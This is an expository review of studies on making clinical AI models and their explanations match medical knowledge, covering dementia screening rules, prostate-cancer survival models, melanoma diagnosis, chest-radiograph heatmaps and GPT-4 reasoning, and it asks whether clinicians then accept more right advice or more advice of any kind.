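Developers can restrict a model during training so that it follows medical knowledge, or keep the model and rewrite its explanations in the terms clinicians use. Either change deliberately increases congruence with clinical knowledge, so researchers can compare how clinicians respond with and without it. The most important question in each comparison is whether clinicians accepted more advice only when it was right, or accepted more advice whether it was right or wrong.

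### A rule that treats a symptom as a sign of health

Screening for dementia shows why a developer might want to restrict a model. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, used records from a registry for Alzheimer's disease. Each record held a person's answers to two short tests of memory, attention and orientation. In one item, the examiner reads out a name and address and asks for them again some minutes later. Doctors normally add up the errors and suspect dementia above a certain total. The researchers thought that a computer could do better by giving some questions more weight than others, and it did, but the rules it learned made little sense to neurologists. A program called FOCL produced this list from 300 records:

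| Line | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 5 years of education, does not know the date, does not know the name of a nearby street | Normal |
| 2 | Needs more than 2 repetitions to recite the address correctly, older than 86 | Normal |
| 3 | More than 9 years of education, fewer than 2 mistakes recalling the address | Normal |
| 4 | Everyone else | Impaired |

The user starts at the top and stops at the first line that fits. For example, a 70-year-old woman with ten years of education makes two mistakes when she recalls the address. If she knows neither the date nor the street, line 1 fits and the result is "normal". If she does know the date, none of the first three lines fits and the result is "impaired", so a correct answer makes her result worse.

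FOCL produces such lines because it adds conditions one at a time, each time picking the one that best separates normal from impaired people among the records that meet the conditions so far. Fewer records remain as the line grows, so a few misdiagnosed patients or lucky guesses can make a meaningless condition look informative. Several conditions may also be almost equally good, and FOCL then picks the one that scores slightly better, even if it is medically odd. Pazzani and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a computer searched for every decision tree that fitted 20 training examples and found more than 25,000.

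To address this, the researchers put a monotonicity constraint on each input. The user declares in advance whether impairment becomes more or less likely as the input increases, and FOCL discards any condition that contradicts this. A line that classifies people as normal can then require that they made fewer than a certain number of mistakes, but never that they made more. The researchers also declared that impairment becomes more likely with age and less likely with education.

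### What a constraint does to accuracy

Pazzani and colleagues found almost the same accuracy with the constraints (90.7%) as without them (90.6%), even though the constraints left the program fewer conditions to choose from. They ran 50 trials, each with 210 records for training and 105 for testing. The unconstrained lists contained an average of 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13 contradicted medical expectation. The constrained lists were slightly shorter and contained no such conditions. When the researchers reversed all the constraints, accuracy fell to 88.1%, so the medical content of the constraints mattered. The same team then added a second screening problem, the risk of intellectual disability. *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (Pazzani, Mani and Shankle, 2001) reports that the constrained rules were at least as accurate as the others on both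 problems.

A few hundred records and a short list of rules are far from current practice. Vallon, Overman and colleagues repeated the idea on a much larger scale in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*. They used 23 inputs to predict which of 85,432 American patients with prostate cancer would be alive ten years after treatment. The patients were diagnosed in 2004 or 2005 and all had surgery or radiotherapy, and about three quarters were alive at ten years.

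In a survey, the researchers asked five clinicians how they expected an increase in each input to affect the chance of survival if everything else stayed the same. They kept the inputs for which a majority expected the effect to always go in one direction, and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. Nine remained: age, a score for other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, two grades of how abnormal the tumour looks under a microscope, and the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein that is often raised in prostate cancer. An increase in any of the nine should never raise predicted survival.

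They then trained two versions of a boosted-tree model, with and without these nine constraints. A boosted-tree model adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the trees before it. In the constrained version, the training algorithm cannot add a branch that breaks a constraint, for example by giving patients with a higher stage a better predicted survival than otherwise identical patients with a lower stage.

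The researchers compared the unconstrained and constrained models by varying one input while keeping the rest fixed. They set the stage of the original tumour to its lowest value for all 17,087 patients in the test set, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each higher stage. In the unconstrained model, predicted survival went up and down as the stage increased, even though the model had learned from 68,345 patients. The same happened with PSA and one of the tumour grades. These irregularities were not limited to rare values with little data. In the constrained model, predicted survival no longer rose as these inputs increased.

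Both versions nevertheless had an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.77. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen survivor than to a randomly chosen patient who died. The two versions ranked patients equally well, so a developer who looked only at this score would have no reason to prefer the one that doctors find sensible.

Vallon and colleagues also drew 300 random training sets at each of 18 sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constrained version did better with 100 or 200 patients. With more patients, the constrained and unconstrained versions performed alike. This fits the argument in *Learning from Sparse Data by Exploiting Monotonicity Constraints* (Altendorf, Restificar and Dietterich, 2005) that an algorithm with little data needs more prior knowledge to narrow down the possible models. Reversing the constraints made the prostate model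 worse at every size, as it had the dementia rules.

Constraints of this kind therefore do not seem to reduce accuracy, at least on these problems. But with enough data they did not improve it either, which limits what a clinician can infer from the result. The constraint applies to every prediction, so explanations will show a higher stage counting against survival whether the prediction is right or wrong. A doctor who had learned to distrust an explanation when an input pointed the wrong way would lose that warning, even though the model would rank patients no better than before. The strongest argument for the constraint is that a model with sensible behaviour may perform better in a hospital unlike the ones that supplied the data. Vallon and colleagues tested the models with and without the constraint on patients from the same national database, so their results do not show whether this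 is true.

### Whether experts prefer the constrained model

In the 1997 study, two neurologists rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each of 32 lists when screening patients. Sixteen lists were learned with constraints and 16 without. Each was printed on its own sheet, and the lists were in random order.

| | Average rating, unconstrained | Average rating, constrained |
|---|---|---|
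| Neurologist who had worked on the project for a year | 3.25 | 5.56 |
| Neurologist with no connection to it | 0.25 | 2.38 |

One of the two neurologists worked on the project and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules, so the other's ratings, which rose by almost as much, are better evidence. Willingness also correlated more strongly with the number of violations in a list (absolute correlations of 0.43 and 0.62 for the two neurologists) than with the number of conditions (0.21 and 0.02). Much of the research on comprehensible models had assumed that shorter models are better. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) likewise found no strong preference for simple rules in about 3,000 judgments collected online.

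A rating of 2.38 is still close to a refusal, and the third line of one constrained list may explain why. It classes anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, so nobody with that much education can reach the "impaired" line below it. A retired professor who could remember nothing of the address and could not say the months backwards would pass the screening. The line satisfies the constraint because more education does make dementia less likely, but no neurologist would screen patients that way. The monotonicity constraint ensures that an input affects the diagnosis in the right direction, but the size of that effect and the input's place in the diagnosis still depend on the data.

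*Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* confirms the preference on both screening problems, where experts were on average more willing to use the constrained rules. However, experts in both studies judged whether to adopt a rule, with no patient in front of them. Neither study tested whether they would follow the rule when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong. The constrained rules for dementia were no more accurate, so better advice cannot explain why the neurologists were more willing to use them.

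The prostate cancer study was closer to clinical practice because it showed clinicians explanations for individual patients. Six clinicians each saw 36 patients, 216 in all. For each patient, they compared two SHAP bar charts, one from the constrained model and one from the unconstrained model. Each chart showed the five most important inputs and their contributions to predicted survival. The clinicians chose the chart they thought showed the better prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. Beforehand, they watched a ten-minute video about the task and answered ten questions to check that they understood it, but nobody told them how the models differed.

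For this test Vallon and colleagues trained the models on only 400 patients, a size at which the two versions perform similarly but behave differently. They also chose the model pairs, and half of the patients, from those with the largest differences. They measured the difference between two explanations by adding up the gaps between the contributions. If one model gave the man with pneumonia 9 points for lactate and 6 for age, and another gave him 4 and 8, with everything else equal, the difference would be 5 + 2 = 7 points.

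Clinicians became more likely to choose the constrained model as this distance grew. The log-odds rose by 0.29 per unit (p = 0.031), which multiplies the odds by about 1.34. If a clinician had a 50% chance of choosing the constrained model, a one-unit increase in distance would correspond to a 57% chance. Vallon and colleagues take this as initial evidence that developers could one day train risk models on clinicians' preferences, much as they already train language models on people's choices between two answers.

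But according to the appendix, clinicians chose the constrained model only 47.7% of the time overall (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%). This was no better than chance, even though a survey of clinicians had shaped that model. Their average confidence was also no higher when they chose it (2.62, against 2.65 for the other model).

The two results are also hard to reconcile. If clinicians could not see small differences, they should have split evenly when the charts were similar and favoured the constrained model when the charts differed more, which would have put the overall rate above 50%. Assuming the rate was 47.7% at the average distance of about 5.1, and ignoring differences between the model pairs, the slope implies that clinicians chose the constrained model about 62% of the time at a distance of 7.1 but only about 34% of the time at 3.1. Nobody has proposed a reason why experts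 should prefer the misaligned model when the difference is small. With six clinicians and only one opinion on each patient, chance could plausibly explain some of the pattern.

The type of display probably explains why the neurologists reacted so clearly and these clinicians did not. The line "does not know the date, therefore normal" is absurd on its own. A SHAP chart shows one patient, with one value for each input. If it showed that a PSA of 12 lowered a man's predicted survival by 3 points, any clinician would accept that. The clinician would notice the fault only by comparing the chart with that of a similar man whose PSA of 10 lowered his predicted survival by 5 points. So experts who know enough to reject a model can still see nothing wrong with its explanations if they view them one patient at a time.

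The experiment also did not test whether the chart a clinician found more sensible gave the more accurate prediction for each patient. The database records who survived, but the published analysis relates the clinicians' choices only to the distance between the charts.

### Measuring how well an explanation matches an expert's reasons

Other researchers have worked on the explanation, and they first need to measure how well it fits clinical knowledge. The easiest way is to ask clinicians. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians at one institution rated SHAP explanations from a model that predicts diabetes remission after weight-loss surgery. Average scores for how well the leading inputs fitted clinical experience and established principles reached 4.60. The clinicians were nearly as positive (4.40) about eating frequency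 and snacking, which the usual scoring methods for these patients tend to leave out. The researchers warn against treating the ratings as evidence of clinical benefit.

Another weakness of these ratings is that the clinician has already seen the answer. A participant in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with cardiovascular staff, expected the heart-failure marker NT-proBNP to be the most relevant input and said of the SHAP chart, "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." That may be true, but people easily come to believe they would have guessed something once they have been told it.

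In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by collecting the clinicians' reasons first, and they designed their system to give the same type of reasons. With only a heatmap, a dermatologist would have to guess whether the model had relied on a suspicious feature or on a ruler or surgeon's pen mark in the same place.

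To remove that guesswork, the researchers had 14 dermatologists mark and name the diagnostic features in 3,611 magnified photographs of skin lesions, then trained a model to detect those features. The system diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two features typical of melanoma. It then names them in a sentence and outlines them on the photograph. The named features are therefore part of how the system reached its diagnosis, unlike a rationale that a language model adds afterwards. How the model recognises each feature is still as unclear as in any other image classifier.

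In the first phase of the study, clinicians diagnosed lesions without help and picked their reasons from the same vocabulary. The researchers compared the two sets of reasons with the Dice coefficient:

overlap = 2 × number of shared reasons / (number the clinician gave + number the system gave).

If a clinician and the system each give three reasons and one is on both lists, the overlap is 2 × 1 / (3 + 3), or 0.33. A value of 1 means the lists are identical. The average overlap was 0.27 between clinicians and the system and 0.28 between two clinicians looking at the same lesion, so the system matched a dermatologist's reasons about as well as another dermatologist did.

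That is an achievement for the system, but it also shows that expert knowledge can be a loose standard. An explanation that fits one dermatologist's reasons may not fit another's, and a clinician learns little from a mismatch with her own list if her colleagues' lists would differ from it just as much. Overlap was also higher when clinician and system both diagnosed melanoma (0.46) than when both diagnosed a nevus, a harmless mole (0.23). A clinician who trusted only the diagnoses whose reasons resembled her own would tend to doubt the system more about moles than about melanomas, even where it was equally reliable.

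Chanda and colleagues also compared the image regions that clinicians marked with those that most influenced the model. The overlap was 0.48 for their system and 0.39 for a standard image classifier. The lesion influenced their system far more than did the surrounding skin, which contains nothing useful for telling melanoma from a mole. Yet its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of melanomas and moles it classified correctly, was 81%, against 80% for the standard classifier. As with the prostate cancer models, the developers brought the model much closer to expert reasoning, but its accuracy stayed about the same.

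### Whether clinicians accept only more of the right advice

Better alignment with clinical knowledge may still help clinicians use the same advice more wisely, so researchers need to measure alignment separately from its effect on decisions. *Clinical XAI*, a review of 97 studies, treats the two as different kinds of evaluation, partly for this reason. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision behaviour* (Hur and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest demonstration that a familiar explanation changes decisions. The researchers recruited 63 surgeons and physicians experienced in prescribing blood products before operations. Participants worked through written cases, six for each type of display, and made a decision before and after seeing the software's advice. The advice came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical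 explanation. The researchers varied the order of the displays so that practice would not favour any of them.

| Average score | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Trust (out of 40) | 25.8 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

At these weights of advice, a surgeon who planned to order two units of blood and then saw advice to order six would order four with the result alone and almost five with the clinical explanation. Every score rose at each step, and clinicians who trusted the system more also tended to accept more of its advice.

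The experiment does not isolate the effect of congruence, because the clinical explanation was added to the SHAP chart. Clinicians may have responded to its medical content, to the extra information, or to the convenience of reading words instead of bars. A fair test would compare it with an added text of the same length that fitted clinical knowledge less well. A larger limitation is that none of these scores accounts for whether the advice was right. The results show that clinical explanations are persuasive, though Hur and colleagues present the results as a guide to best practice.

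The melanoma study went further and reported how clinicians responded to wrong advice. Clinicians worked first unaided, then with the system's diagnoses, and finally with both diagnoses and explanations. Their average balanced accuracy was 66.2% unaided, 72.3% with the diagnoses and 73.2% with both. The diagnoses clearly helped, but the further gain of 0.9 points from the explanations could easily have been chance (p = 0.34). With explanations added, 52 of the 116 participants improved and 34 got worse.

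By contrast, clinicians had significantly more confidence in their own diagnoses and more trust in the system when it gave explanations in their terms. Chanda and colleagues also found that trust increased more where the system's reasons overlapped more with the clinician's. This is the most direct evidence in these studies that congruence with clinicians' reasoning itself produces trust. Whether this extra trust is desirable depends on whether the overlap is also greater when the system's diagnosis is correct.

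Their willingness to follow the system rose too. Agreement with its diagnoses increased from 77.1% to 79.5% (p = 0.009), and agreement with its wrong diagnoses from 63.0% to 67.9%. Since agreement with wrong advice rose by more than the overall figure, agreement with right advice must have risen by less. If about a fifth of the diagnoses were wrong, as the system's accuracy suggests, the figures work out roughly as follows:

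| Clinicians agreed with | Diagnosis only | Diagnosis with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| All advice (measured) | 77.1% | 79.5% |
| Wrong advice (measured) | 63.0% | 67.9% |
| Right advice (estimated) | 80.6% | 82.4% |
| Gap between right and wrong | 17.6 points | 14.5 points |

On these numbers, the explanations made clinicians slightly worse at telling right advice from wrong. The evidence is weak, because the rise for wrong advice was not statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9). But there is no sign that the explanations helped, even though the system's reasons matched dermatologists' reasons about as closely as dermatologists' reasons match one another's.

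*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2024), a later study by much the same group, reported a better result with an improved model. In this study, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 lesions while a camera tracked their eyes. Their balanced accuracy was 79.9% with the system's diagnoses alone and 82.7% with explanations as well (p = 0.013). On 16 lesions, that gain amounts to less than half an extra correct diagnosis per dermatologist. The dermatologists saw the same photographs twice, always with the explanations the second time, so part of the gain may have come from seeing the photographs again. A comparison group that saw the diagnoses alone both times would have shown how much.

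The researchers do not report agreement separately for right and wrong advice, but their other figures give some indication of whether clinicians accepted more or less wrong advice. When there are only two possible diagnoses, rejecting wrong advice always gives the correct one. Accuracy therefore counts the right advice that clinicians accept and the wrong advice they reject, while agreement counts all the advice they accept. If accuracy rises by more than agreement, clinicians must be accepting less wrong advice. In the earlier study, accuracy rose by less than agreement, which fits the measured increase in accepted errors. In the later study, dermatologists agreed with the system in 644 of the 753 readings with eye-tracking data before they had explanations, and in 658 afterwards. Agreement rose by 1.9 points and accuracy by 2.8, which suggests that the dermatologists accepted less wrong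 advice.

The explanations may have helped dermatologists reject some wrong advice, but the difference amounts to only three or four of the 753 readings, and the accuracy figures cover more readings than the agreement figures do. A count of the wrong diagnoses that each dermatologist accepted, with and without explanations, would show directly whether the explanations helped.

In the eye-tracking data, dermatologists who saw only the system's diagnosis averaged 14.2 fixations per lesion when they agreed with it and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages were 16.7 and 22.7. Chanda and colleagues associate the extra fixations with greater mental effort. Difficult lesions also attracted more fixations, so disagreement may not have been the cause. Explanations added about three fixations whether or not the dermatologists agreed with the system, and they gave the dermatologists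 more to look at, so there is little indication that they directed scrutiny to the cases that most needed it. Based on these figures, a dermatologist who makes the same mistake as the system will probably make fewer fixations on that lesion, because no disagreement alerts her to the error.

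## Experiments on diagnosis: heatmaps, similar cases and written reasoning

*An Evaluation of Explanations of Probabilistic Inference* (Suermondt and Cooper, 1993), one of the earliest experiments on explanations in diagnosis, deliberately left out wrong advice. It tested INSITE, a program that explains the conclusions of a Bayesian belief network, a diagram that links diseases to findings and stores how probable each is given the others. The network had 37 variables and gave anaesthetists the probabilities of several emergencies during surgery. INSITE showed which findings supported a conclusion, which conflicted with it, and the chain of variables through which each finding affected it.

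Thirteen residents and medical students each assessed ten cases, once unaided and once after seeing the network's conclusions. For half of the cases, they could also ask INSITE for explanations. They added a new incorrect diagnosis to their list in 7 of 65 readings with the conclusions alone and in 1 of 65 with explanations. Explanations also made them more confident. But Suermondt and Cooper had picked only cases that the network diagnosed correctly, because they did not want to mislead anyone, so every improvement meant agreeing more closely with the program. They left open whether explaining a misleading conclusion would create false confidence or help users reject the conclusion.

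### A biased model with revealing heatmaps

Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this directly with 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each participant reviewed up to nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, which included the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest radiograph. They judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. Their baseline accuracy, measured on two cases without AI, was 73.0%. Six other cases included a model's estimates, three from a standard model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased. About half of the participants, chosen at random, also saw heatmaps.

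| Advice | Change in accuracy from baseline | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 points | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

Heatmaps recovered 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost to the biased model, or about a fifth. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so heatmaps could have added to the loss or undone nearly two thirds of it. The trial therefore does not exclude a moderate benefit, but it makes a full recovery very unlikely. It also gives no sign that heatmaps made clinicians follow the biased model more closely. We would expect them to do so if heatmaps simply made any advice more persuasive.

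The small benefit is surprising because the heatmaps showed the bias. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (2023), an account of the trial by the researchers' own university, reproduces two of them. The standard model's heatmap, from a patient with pneumonia, has colour over one lung. The other heatmap is from the biased model, which the researchers had trained to predict age. They presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia, so patients aged 80 or older were rated as highly likely to have the disease. This heatmap, from a patient without pneumonia, has colour over the collarbones, chest bones and spine, where low bone density reveals age, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia.

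By the argument from Bayes' rule, this is close to the best case for explanations, because the researchers had arranged for wrong outputs to come with incongruent heatmaps. Accuracy with the biased model would have returned to about 73% if every clinician had ignored the model whenever the heatmap highlighted the bones, but most clinicians did not use this information.

Jabbour argues that clinicians have to understand both an explanation and what it communicates. In this case, they had to know that the colour marked influence on the model's output and not signs of disease. They had to notice that it lay over bone, even though the ribs and spine cross the lungs on a flat image. They then had to realise that bone has no bearing on pneumonia and conclude that they should ignore the model's estimate, while also considering the fever, the blood tests and the radiograph. Yang and colleagues' participants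 could recognise a toaster for themselves, but the clinicians may have been unsure of the diagnosis and taken the model's confidence as a reason to doubt their own reading of the heatmap.

This result counts against the assumption behind the FDA's Criterion 4. These clinicians could see that the advice was based on bone, yet they still had most of the drop in accuracy that clinicians without heatmaps had.

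### Heatmaps for grading tumours and finding lesions

Doctors who specialise in the disease might read heatmaps better. Jin and Fatehi asked 35 neurosurgeons to grade gliomas, a type of brain tumour, on 25 MRI scans each. The model was 88.0% accurate. The researchers chose SmoothGrad from 16 heatmap methods because it reflected the model's decision process most faithfully. SmoothGrad makes many copies of a scan, adds random noise to each, and averages their pixel-by-pixel heatmaps. This choice put faithfulness ahead of plausibility, as Jin and colleagues recommend.

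The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% when they worked alone, 87.7% with the model's prediction and 88.5% with the prediction and the heatmap. Over 25 scans, the prediction added 1.3 correct grades per surgeon, and the heatmap added only another 0.2. If those scans were typical for the model, a surgeon who copied every prediction would have scored about 88%, roughly what the surgeons scored with the model's help. These averages do not show whether the heatmap helped anyone recognise a wrong prediction.

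*Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration* reports a much clearer benefit. Radiologists inspected 50 chest X-rays and decided whether each showed at least one lung lesion. Their balanced accuracy averaged 79.1% with an unexplained AI and 83.8% with an explained one, a difference of 4.7 points (confidence interval 1.1 to 8.3). The disease detection rate was 90.4% in both groups, so the improvement came from fewer false alarms. These figures imply that radiologists correctly identified about 77% of healthy X-rays with the explained AI, against about 68% with the unexplained one.

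The difference in tasks probably explains much of the contrast. When the task is to detect a lesion, a heatmap marks where the lesion should be, and the radiologist can use her everyday skill at reading scans to check whether one is there. When the task is to grade a glioma, the surgeon usually knows where the tumour is and needs to know how aggressive it is. She can't use a heatmap to check the grade, because it would look much the same whether the grade was right or wrong.

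### Marked regions and comparison images

Prinster, Mahmood and colleagues (2024) compared marked regions with an example-based explanation. Their participants were 132 radiologists and 88 internists and emergency physicians. Each physician read eight chest radiographs and then saw the advice of an AI assistant called ChestAId, which was right in six cases and wrong in two. One group saw the advice with a box around the relevant part of the radiograph. The other group saw it with a typical radiograph of the suggested diagnosis beside the patient's own, and a note that the AI had found the two similar.

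ChestAId was a fictional system. Three radiologists drew the boxes and chose the comparison images for both correct and incorrect advice. The explanations were therefore about as plausible as experts could make them, but there was no model for them to be faithful to. The displayed confidence was a random number between 65% and 94%, so it also gave no information about whether the advice was right.

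| | Box on the radiograph | Comparison image |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnosis when the advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

Boxes were clearly better when the advice was right. When it was wrong, physicians reached the correct diagnosis only about a quarter of the time with either display, and the small difference in favour of comparison images could easily be due to chance. Only 429 of the 1,735 readings involved wrong advice, so the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. With this mix of right and wrong advice, overall accuracy was about 75% with boxes and 70% with comparison images. If the percentages in the table held at other error rates, boxes would remain ahead unless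 the AI was wrong more than three quarters of the time. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy would therefore choose boxes, but average accuracy does not measure whether doctors can recognise an error.

The times suggest that they mostly could not. Physicians who suspect a mistake usually go back to the image, yet these physicians spent almost exactly as long on wrong advice as on right. Prinster and colleagues also calculated how quickly each physician agreed with the advice, which they call "simple trust" and describe as reliance without verification. Boxes increased it by nearly the same amount for right and wrong advice. Physicians did not rate the two displays differently for usefulness, so asking which they preferred would not have revealed the effect.

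Results varied widely between cases. One radiograph showed a broken rib, which is easy to overlook. When the advice was right, 64% of physicians who saw a box named the fracture, compared with 46% of those who saw a comparison image. When the advice wrongly called it a lung nodule, 22% of those with a box and 6% of those with a comparison image named the fracture. But when the advice mistook a dislocated joint at the collarbone for a thickening of the lung's lining, only 13% of those with a box were correct, compared with 30% of those with a comparison image. Each percentage for wrong advice comes from only 23 to 31 readings, too few to show which findings a box helps with.

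Prinster and colleagues had no group that saw the advice without an explanation, so they cannot show whether either display was better or worse than no explanation. An earlier study, *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, found that explained advice helped physicians when the advice was correct.

### When the advice is always right

*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (Gomez, Smith and colleagues, 2024) tested only correct AI advice, so it could not show whether explanations help clinicians spot wrong advice. The participants were 121 American clinicians who treat patients by video or phone. Each judged eight patients from a short description and a smartphone photograph of the throat. For the first four, they saw the Modified Centor Score, a standard checklist of age, fever, cough,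 swollen glands and pus on the tonsils. For the other four, they saw an AI's verdict, which the researchers had written by hand, with one of three kinds of support: figures for the AI's performance, a bar chart of how much redness, pus and other signs had contributed, or photographs of similar and contrasting patients.

| Support | Strep cases recognised | Other cases recognised | Agreement with the advice |
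|---|---|---|---|
| Centor score | 10% | 75% | 42% |
| AI with performance figures | 62% | 77% | 69% |
| AI with feature contributions | 60% | 65% | 63% |
| AI with similar cases | 62% | 90% | 76% |

Half of the cases were strep, so average accuracy is halfway between the first two columns of figures. Apart from rounding, it equals the last column in every row, because the AI's advice was always right and clinicians were therefore right whenever they agreed with it. The table can't show whether similar cases, which look like the best explanation, helped clinicians judge the advice or only made them more willing to accept anything the AI proposed.

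Even the comparison with the Centor score is less impressive than it looks. The AI gave a plain "positive" or "negative", whereas the score gave a probability, which was only 11% to 17% for the patients who did have strep. A clinician who saw those numbers and predicted "no strep" was interpreting them sensibly, but the researchers counted her as wrong and as having disagreed with the score. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that the displayed probabilities were low and that agreeing with incorrect advice would have different implications.

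Clinicians in the study agreed with the AI far more often than with the Centor score, but reported trusting it less when it came with performance figures or feature contributions. On a seven-point scale, they rated their trust in the AI at 4.65 with performance figures and 4.62 with feature contributions, compared with 4.95 for the score. They also wanted to confirm more of the negative results, requesting a laboratory test for 51% of patients without strep when they saw feature contributions, compared with 30% when they used the Centor score. Ordering a test is a reasonable response to advice that clinicians cannot judge, and it would have protected patients if the AI had been wrong, but it also removes much of the point of a remote diagnosis.

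### Written reasoning from a language model

A language model can give its reasons in sentences, which should be easier to check than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this with 101 American radiologists in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 patients from a short history and one or two CT or MRI images, taken from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They typed their diagnoses rather than choosing from a list. One group worked without AI, and the others saw GPT-4's output, including its mistakes, in one of three formats. GPT-4 was already an older model when the experiment took place in late 2025.

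The bare answer gave one diagnosis with little or no reasoning. The differential diagnosis listed five possibilities in order of likelihood, each with a short justification. The chain-of-thought explanation worked through the case step by step and ended with one diagnosis. Even the bare answers averaged 63 words, compared with 209 for the differential diagnoses and 189 for the chain-of-thought explanations.

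The formats gave different answers for one patient. A 59-year-old woman had a painful, inflamed right eye that had been blind for years, a mass behind it, and signs of cancer in her liver, lymph nodes and spine. The correct diagnosis was a melanoma that had begun in the eye. The bare answer was cancer that had probably spread from the eye, possibly from a melanoma. The list put "metastatic carcinoma" first and left out melanoma. In the chain of thought, the model took the long-standing blindness as a sign of an old disease of the eye itself and settled on melanoma. One step was headed "Pathological Confirmation", although the case said only that surgeons had removed the eye to obtain tissue and gave no result. A careful reader could have caught that flaw, but it was no reason to reject the diagnosis.

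| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | +5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) |
| List of five | 65% for the first item, 80% for the whole list | +2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) |
| Chain of thought | 80% | +12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |

The chain of thought was also 7.2 points better than the bare answer (0.3 to 14.2) and 9.7 points better than the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians find and correct errors in the model's predictions.

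### Whether the reasoning exposed errors

The results count against that conclusion, because radiologists who saw the chain of thought did not reject more wrong diagnoses than those who saw the bare answer. Those who saw the chain of thought followed wrong diagnoses 30.4% of the time. Those who saw the bare answer followed them 25.0% of the time when the brief accompanying text was correct and 30.6% when it was not.

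The number of radiologists in each group and the published percentages together imply approximate counts:

| | Bare answer | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted right advice | 320 of 360 (89%) | 340 of 368 (92%) |
| Accepted wrong advice | 34 of 120 (28%) | 28 of 92 (30%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 61 points | 62 points |
| Accepted right advice, as a share of all readings | 67% | 74% |

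The gap between the acceptance rates is practically the same in both groups. The last row shows that readings in which a radiologist accepted right advice made up about 7 percentage points more of the total with the chain of thought, which is as large as the whole advantage in accuracy. Nearly two thirds of that increase arose because GPT-4 was right about 16 patients instead of 15 when it wrote out its reasoning. The rest arose because radiologists accepted a little more of the right advice, and their rejection of wrong advice made no measurable contribution to the better accuracy.

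A hospital may still have good reason to ask a language model to reason step by step, because doing so can improve its answers. Radiologists would get that benefit without reading the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues report that GPT-4 alone was more accurate than any of the groups, so a radiologist who copied every chain-of-thought diagnosis would have been more accurate than her group's average.

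Several further analyses in the paper were meant to separate the effect of the format from that of the output's quality, and their results conflict. In a regression that accounted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the chain of thought kept a significant advantage over the bare answer (p = 0.016), with odds of a correct diagnosis about 1.66 times as high. That would raise a radiologist's accuracy from 70% to 79%, and it is the best evidence that the written reasoning itself had an effect. But when the researchers kept only the patients for whom all three formats were right or all three wrong, they found no significant effect. Accuracy was 94.0% with the chain of thought, 89.6% with the bare answer and 95.8% with the list. They point out that this restriction removes the patients for whom AI support made the most difference.

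Adjusting for the radiologists' experience, computer skills and similar characteristics leaves an advantage of 7.0 points over the bare answer, with an interval from −0.9 to 14.9. The paper gives the same estimate and interval for a comparison with the group that had no AI, so one of the two descriptions is probably wrong. Adjusting for decision time and for the length of the outputs and answers shrinks the advantage to about 2.5 points. This last adjustment may remove part of the explanation's own effect, because an explanation consists of extra words that take time to read. Each format had only 23 to 30 radiologists, and nobody measured how well they diagnosed before they saw the AI, so a few stronger radiologists in one group could produce a difference of several points.

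Other evidence suggests that the radiologists were not judging the diagnosis by its reasoning. They accepted correct diagnoses 90.8% of the time when the chain of thought was correct and 94.0% of the time when it contained errors. Accepting those diagnoses was the right decision, but someone who checked each step and rejected advice with a faulty one would have accepted fewer of the diagnoses with flawed explanations. The radiologists probably compared the final diagnosis with the images and their own knowledge instead.

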